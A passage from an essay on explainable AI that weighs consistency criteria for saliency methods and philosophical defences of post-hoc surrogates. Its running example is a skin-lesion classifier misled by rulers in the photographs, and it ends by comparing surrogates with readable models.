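Here z is an input together with the network's output, X(z) is the explanation, d′ and d measure distance between cases and between explanations, and the Greek letters are tolerances. Schuster and Boge state the same conditions for whole networks. The weight-randomisation check is then a test of the second condition, since a trained network and a random one are very different. (They write that most saliency maps fail it, which overstates the 2018 results, where gradients and GradCAM passed.)

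The other criterion compares methods. Two methods X and X̂ should give nearly the same explanation of the same case:

d( X(z), φ( X̂(z) ) ) < ε

The function φ converts one kind of explanation into the other. The methods should also not agree when they explain different cases, because methods that always agree may do so for the wrong reasons. Schuster and Boge want each method to meet the first criterion before its agreement with other methods counts.

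They acknowledge that explanations can take different forms, but say that a conversion usually exists, and cite a method that turns Shapley values into heat maps. Two very different photographs may deserve the same explanation, for instance if the network relied on a ruler in both, so they offer a weaker requirement that such matches be rare. They also accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong, but reply that without a known answer, consistency is generally the only way to increase trust. That seems too strong, because a researcher who can run the network can often test an explanation directly by changing the input.

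The criteria would miss some shared errors. If several methods all behave like edge detectors, they will agree on each photograph, and their maps will differ between photographs because the edges differ. Only a comparison with a different network, such as a random one, would reveal the error. Even that comparison can miss a shared error that depends on the weights. For example, if a ruler has pushed the melanoma score to its maximum, every method based on the gradient at that image will miss the ruler's influence, but all their maps will still change when the weights do.

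Some methods that seem separate are also the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network without constant terms, ε-LRP and DeepLift give exactly the gradient multiplied by the input, so agreement among the three methods counts as only one piece of evidence.

The opposite mistake is to distrust methods for disagreeing when they answer different questions. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, but their example of a goal, explaining an individual decision, is too broad to rule this out. Suppose an image contains a ruler and an ink mark, and either is enough for the network's decision. Removing only the ruler changes nothing, so its removal score is 0, but its Shapley value is 1/2 because the two features share the credit equally. Both scores correctly explain the same decision. Schuster and Boge cite the frequent disagreement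 between LIME and SHAP as a reason for distrust, but that disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is wrong.

Faithful explanations can break the consistency rule as well. Suppose a network's output is 0 until a feature reaches 0.5 and then rises by 100 for each further unit. At 0.4999 the output and gradient are both 0, while at 0.5001 the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 100. The gradient explanations differ greatly for these nearly identical inputs because the network's slope changes abruptly at 0.5.

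Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the similarity of whole networks mainly by their outputs. By that measure, the network with neurons A and B is identical to one with only A, but a correct account of the mechanism has to be different for each. They allow that a comparison may sometimes need to consider the architecture, and this is clearly such a case.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing the criteria is a bad sign. It is still unknown how well passing them predicts a correct explanation, and they suggest testing this on tasks where the answer is known, such as those with planted shortcuts. Until then, agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods would go wrong in different ways. If a heat map highlights the ruler and digitally erasing the ruler changes the diagnosis, a shared error is much less likely than if two gradient maps highlight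 it.

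## Whether an inexact explanation can give understanding

Even an explanation that several independent tests support is usually simpler than the network, so it may be wrong somewhere. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin turned this into a general objection to explaining opaque models after training. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes the key passage, which begins "Explanations must be wrong." The argument has three steps:

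1. An explanation that gave the network's answer for every input could do the network's job, so nobody would need the network.
2. If people do need the network, any explanation of it must give a different answer for some inputs.
3. Nobody should trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because the case at hand may be one of the errors.

The first step is true of a surrogate that predicts the network's output for every input, but many explanations don't attempt that. "Adding this scale bar makes the network call this mole malignant" can be exactly right, and no clinic could use it in place of the network. It is incomplete, not wrong. (The proofs that short explanations err also concern complete accounts.)

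The third step also needs more support. Anyone who can run the network on the photograph can check whether the surrogate gives the same answer, but it is much harder to check whether they reach that answer for the same reason.

This is the basis of a second charge, that post-hoc accounts are rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons that are invented after a decision and played no part in it. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites work by Ehsan and colleagues on software that does this openly, writing plausible reasons for a machine's behaviour much as people do when they don't know why they acted.

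A surrogate can be a rationalisation even if nobody intends it to be. Suppose a classifier labels a skin lesion malignant if its border is irregular, if the photograph contains a ruler, or both. A clinic explains the classifier with a simpler rule, "malignant if the border is irregular", and tests the rule on 1,000 photographs. Only 100 of them contain a ruler, and 80 of those 100 show lesions with irregular borders. The border rule matches the classifier on all 900 photographs without a ruler and on 80 of those with one, or 98% in total. The doctors conclude that the classifier has learned some dermatology. A second clinic photographs every lesion beside a ruler, and 100 of its 1,000 lesions have irregular borders. The classifier labels all 1,000 malignant, so the border rule matches it on only 10% of them.

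### Surrogates and the gas law

One reply to both charges comes from the philosophy of science. It accepts that surrogates misdescribe networks, but points out that scientists learn a great deal from models that misdescribe the world. The ideal gas law is an example:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation accounts for both effects. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) in 24 litres at 25 °C, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. For the same amount of gas in half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher.

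Philosophers call a deliberately false assumption of this kind an idealisation. It can make a model simple enough to use, or mark a factor as unimportant, as the gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also remove a factor that matters in order to isolate another. Biologists have modelled vampire bats, which share blood with hungry neighbours, as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see how bats can benefit in the long run from helping those that help in return.

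According to this reply, LIME idealises in all three ways. It replaces the network with a short sum, greys out the parts of the image it scores as unimportant, and ignores large changes to concentrate on small ones.

The comparison defeats the claim that a false model can never explain anything, but it is less convincing as a defence of LIME. Physicists chose to set the attraction to zero, and they know when that is safe. In LIME, a fitting procedure gives most patches a weight of zero because the user asked for only a few, and nobody has checked that the rest don't matter. If either a ruler or an ink mark is enough for the network to predict "melanoma", LIME can score both close to zero when it counts only the nearest altered copies. A user who took those scores to mean that neither object matters would be badly misled.

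Defenders of the comparison concede that a false model can be simple and still be useless, that LIME and SHAP often disagree, and that a surrogate, like a scientific model, must predict correctly before it can be trusted.

A good idealisation needs a known range of cases to which it applies. The border rule is misleading as a general account of the classifier. If it is explicitly limited to photographs without a ruler, it is right about all 900 such photographs at the first clinic, and a doctor at the second clinic would know not to use it.

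### Brief reasons that predict

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation of a network's decision is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict, much better than chance, what the network will do with other inputs. Zerilli is concerned with people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members. Scans of the members' brains would contain far more information but be much less useful.

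The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Similarly, one could say that a network "believes" that snow indicates a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find this shortcut in a classifier of wolves and huskies, which they had trained on pictures chosen to produce it. The explanation is one sentence long, predicts the classifier's mistakes, and tells a person enough to reject the classifier's reasoning.

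But an explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reason for them. Zerilli describes a reoffending model that uses age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, although the model never receives anyone's race. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading in some measure but still valuable, because it exposes the correlation. The difference between race and the model's actual inputs still matters a lot to a prisoner who wants to challenge a score, because correcting an error in the recorded criminal history could change the score but correcting the recorded race could not.

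The border rule has the same fault, and 98% agreement at the first clinic doesn't reveal it. To catch it, the test must include altered photographs, such as the same moles with and without a ruler. Zerilli's standard allows for this because it covers inputs the system has never processed.

Zerilli also cites a study by Dressel and Farid as evidence that a few facts can predict a complicated system. The study found that a classifier using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as an American risk tool with 137 inputs. Zerilli describes the tool itself as predictable from those two inputs, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the classifier reproduced the tool's scores. Two yes/no classifiers that are each right about 65% of people can disagree on up to 70% of them.

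Another argument is that machines should not face a stricter standard than people who do the same job. Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurately people's stated reasons reflect their motives, so the human standard gives no numerical target. The argument also leaves out the fact that an auditor can rerun a network thousands of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. When a better check is so easy to run, it seems reasonable to require it.

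### Understanding as successful use

Páez holds that people demonstrate understanding by what they can do. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming knows the cause but may not understand it. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if part of it were different, and can often repair, improve or exploit it.

On this view an explanation only has to be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An underground map, for example, distorts the distances between stations but has to show the right stations on the right lines. In *The Pragmatic Turn*, Páez says a surrogate should fit the network well, come with a clear statement of its limits, and be understandable to the people who will use it.

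One of Páez's reasons for dropping truth as a requirement is mistaken. He argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would be equally accurate. This shows only that training doesn't determine a unique set of weights. Anyone who has the model file can still read the weights of the network that made the decision.

An advantage of this view is that experimenters can test it, but the results so far are discouraging. Páez cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues showed people a system's advice with a rule, with a counterfactual example or with no explanation. The rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice but did not help them predict the advice in new situations, and the counterfactual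 examples helped with neither. Such studies are also fairly rare. A survey by Keane and colleagues found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on users.

Páez takes this as support for surrogates that cover the whole model, such as decision trees, over explanations of single cases. The evidence is weak by the standard of successful use, because people who saw the rules were no better at predicting new advice, the ability that matters most here.

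The argument also contains a tension. Páez warns against knowing only which inputs go with which outputs, because a pattern in past data may not hold in future data. But a surrogate tree has the same weakness, because it is fitted to those same inputs and outputs. The border rule is such a surrogate, and it failed as soon as a clinic changed how it took photographs.

A doctor at the first clinic could use the border rule successfully for years. Successful use therefore distinguishes a good idealisation from a misleading one only if the misleading one would fail at some of the tasks. For the skin-lesion classifier, one such task is predicting its answers for the same moles with and without a scale bar. Someone who knew what Winkler and colleagues found about the most harmful bar would do well at this, and someone who had only the border rule would not.

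### Truth within stated limits

Oh uses two ideas to defend post-hoc methods as tools for science. In "mediated understanding", researchers learn about the world by moving back and forth between a network's behaviour, a method for interpreting it, existing knowledge and new measurements. Under "bounded factivity", an explanation can be partly false as long as researchers state its limits and test what follows from it.

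The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Most accounts of the disease concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin. When the researchers applied attribution methods to their networks, the best network seemed to rely more on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The analysis also drew attention to fat cells, and the researchers then measured how far these were from islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The fat cells were significantly closer in people with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

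That finding doesn't depend on the heat maps being faithful, because the distances would be the same even if the network had ignored fat cells. So the study is good evidence that post-hoc methods can suggest fruitful hypotheses, but it provides little evidence about whether they described this network correctly. It also doesn't show that nearby fat cells contribute to diabetes, since the disease could affect the tissue instead.

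Oh acknowledges that "bounded factivity" does not yet have measurable criteria for sufficient bounds. For an explanation of a network, it would be enough to state the range of questions it covers and its known error rate. For the border rule, this could be "No errors on 900 photographs without a ruler, 20 errors on 100 with one." That is short enough for any doctor to read, and it would have warned the second clinic. But someone would first have had to think of counting errors separately for the two groups, which is why the search for weak slices matters.

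### Understanding the world by means of a network

The diabetes study used a network to learn about a disease, which is a different aim from understanding the network. Philosophers disagree about whether the first requires the second. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to represent, usually limits us much more than the model's opacity does.

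Sullivan begins with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counter occupy a board, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no counter required a majority of its own kind. Whether the model explains real segregation depends on whether people move house for such reasons, not on whether someone runs it on a computer or with coins on a chessboard. Until surveys provided some evidence that people do, the model showed only how segregation could arise.

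The argument then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient | Future illness, from medical records | Partial |
| Skin-lesion classifier | Cancer, from photographs | Strong, because doctors already diagnose by appearance |
| Face classifier | Sexual orientation, from dating photographs | Very weak |

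Deep Patient did poorly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suggested that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests a person has had is a poor sign of the disease. The model had apparently been using doctors' decisions to order tests as a sign of other diseases. The face classifier correctly picked which of two men was gay 91% of the time when it had five photographs of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation. But the classifier also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating sites, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the difference in how much we learn from the three networks must come from the link, since the networks are equally opaque.

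The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing an opaque model with a non-opaque one that has an equally good link.

The skin-lesion example also counts against the conclusion. It involves the Stanford network, which Roberto Novoa says was influenced by rulers in the images. Sullivan mentions that the training images showed mostly white skin, but doesn't mention the rulers. Dermatologists have a great deal of evidence that links the appearance of a mole to cancer, but none that links rulers to cancer except through their own habits in using them. Whether their evidence supports the network's answers therefore depends on which features the network uses.

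Sullivan's critics argue more generally that researchers can't settle the link without learning something about the model, so the two kinds of understanding are not independent. They also distinguish weak from strong understanding. An opaque network can suggest hypotheses, and Deep Patient shows that illness can be predicted from records, but that doesn't explain why anyone falls ill.

Sullivan agrees with her critics that users need some assurance that a model isn't relying on proxies, but she thinks saliency maps and similar tests can provide enough of it. The critics reply that a saliency map covers only one image at a time and that some kinds of map fail the random-weights check. They are right to want more assurance, given the evidence about rulers and edge-like heat maps.

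Their other argument is less convincing. They point out that nobody fully understands why deep networks do so well on new data, given that the same networks can memorise random labels. Without a theory that explains this, they say, a network may be succeeding for the wrong reasons. But such theories usually concern new data from the same source as the training data. If rulers accompany cancer in both sets of data, a network that relies on rulers will do well on both. Pasting a ruler into a photograph would expose this shortcut, but a proof that the network does well on new data would not. Doctors don't have to know what each weight does to learn about skin cancer from the classifier, as long as they know whether it relies on the lesion.

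### Building readable models instead

Rudin concluded that, for important decisions, people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Oh objects that a readable model is also an approximation, of the world, so anyone who accepts its errors should accept a surrogate's errors about a network. But the two kinds of error have different consequences. If a readable model wrongly calls a mole malignant, the patient can still dispute the rule that produced the decision, whereas an error in a surrogate may lead the patient to dispute a reason that played no part in it.

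Readable models can also be accurate. Letham, Rudin and colleagues predicted strokes with short lists of if-then rules, which did about as well as one standard opaque method and not much worse than two other methods trained on the same data. Páez presents these lists as surrogates, but the researchers fitted them to patients' data, not to another model's outputs, so they are examples of Rudin's alternative. Dressel and Farid's two-variable classifier is another example. If it predicts reoffending as well as a tool with 137 inputs, a court has little reason to use the tool and then try to explain it.

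A readable model can let people spot a dangerous pattern before it does harm. Zerilli cites work by Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia, in which asthma appeared to improve a patient's chances, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could kill people. Caruana and colleagues could see how asthma changed the predicted risk because their model was readable. They still needed medical knowledge to recognise that the pattern was misleading, so even a readable model has to be checked against what is known about the world.

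The strongest examples use tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. A linear model for photographs would need a weight for every pixel value, which would make it impossible to read despite its simple form. A concept bottleneck model can apply a readable rule to named properties, such as an irregular border, but an opaque network still has to predict those properties. If irregular borders and rulers appeared together in its training data, the network's score for "irregular border" might rise whenever a ruler was present, and the readable rule would not reveal this shortcut.

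In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues extended the case for built-in interpretability to language models with Steerling-8B, which was trained to handle missing words. Ordinary models are not trained this way, so even a faithful post-hoc explanation of them can be arbitrary. For example, two ordinary models could give the same answer to every complete film review and rate one review 95% likely to be positive. Removing the word "excellent" from that review might lower the first model's rating to 50% and the second's to 90%, so the word would score 45 points in the first model and 5 in the second. Both scores would be faithful, but the difference between them might be accidental.

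This is a good reason to distrust scores that depend on inputs no one would ever submit, such as photographs with grey patches. It is a much weaker objection to tests that use realistic changes. Clinics photograph moles beside rulers, so a classifier's response to a ruler matters to patients even if it is an accident of training. Building interpretability in also means training a new model, which a hospital that has already bought a classifier usually can't do. The hospital can still paste a scale bar into its own photographs and count the false alarms.
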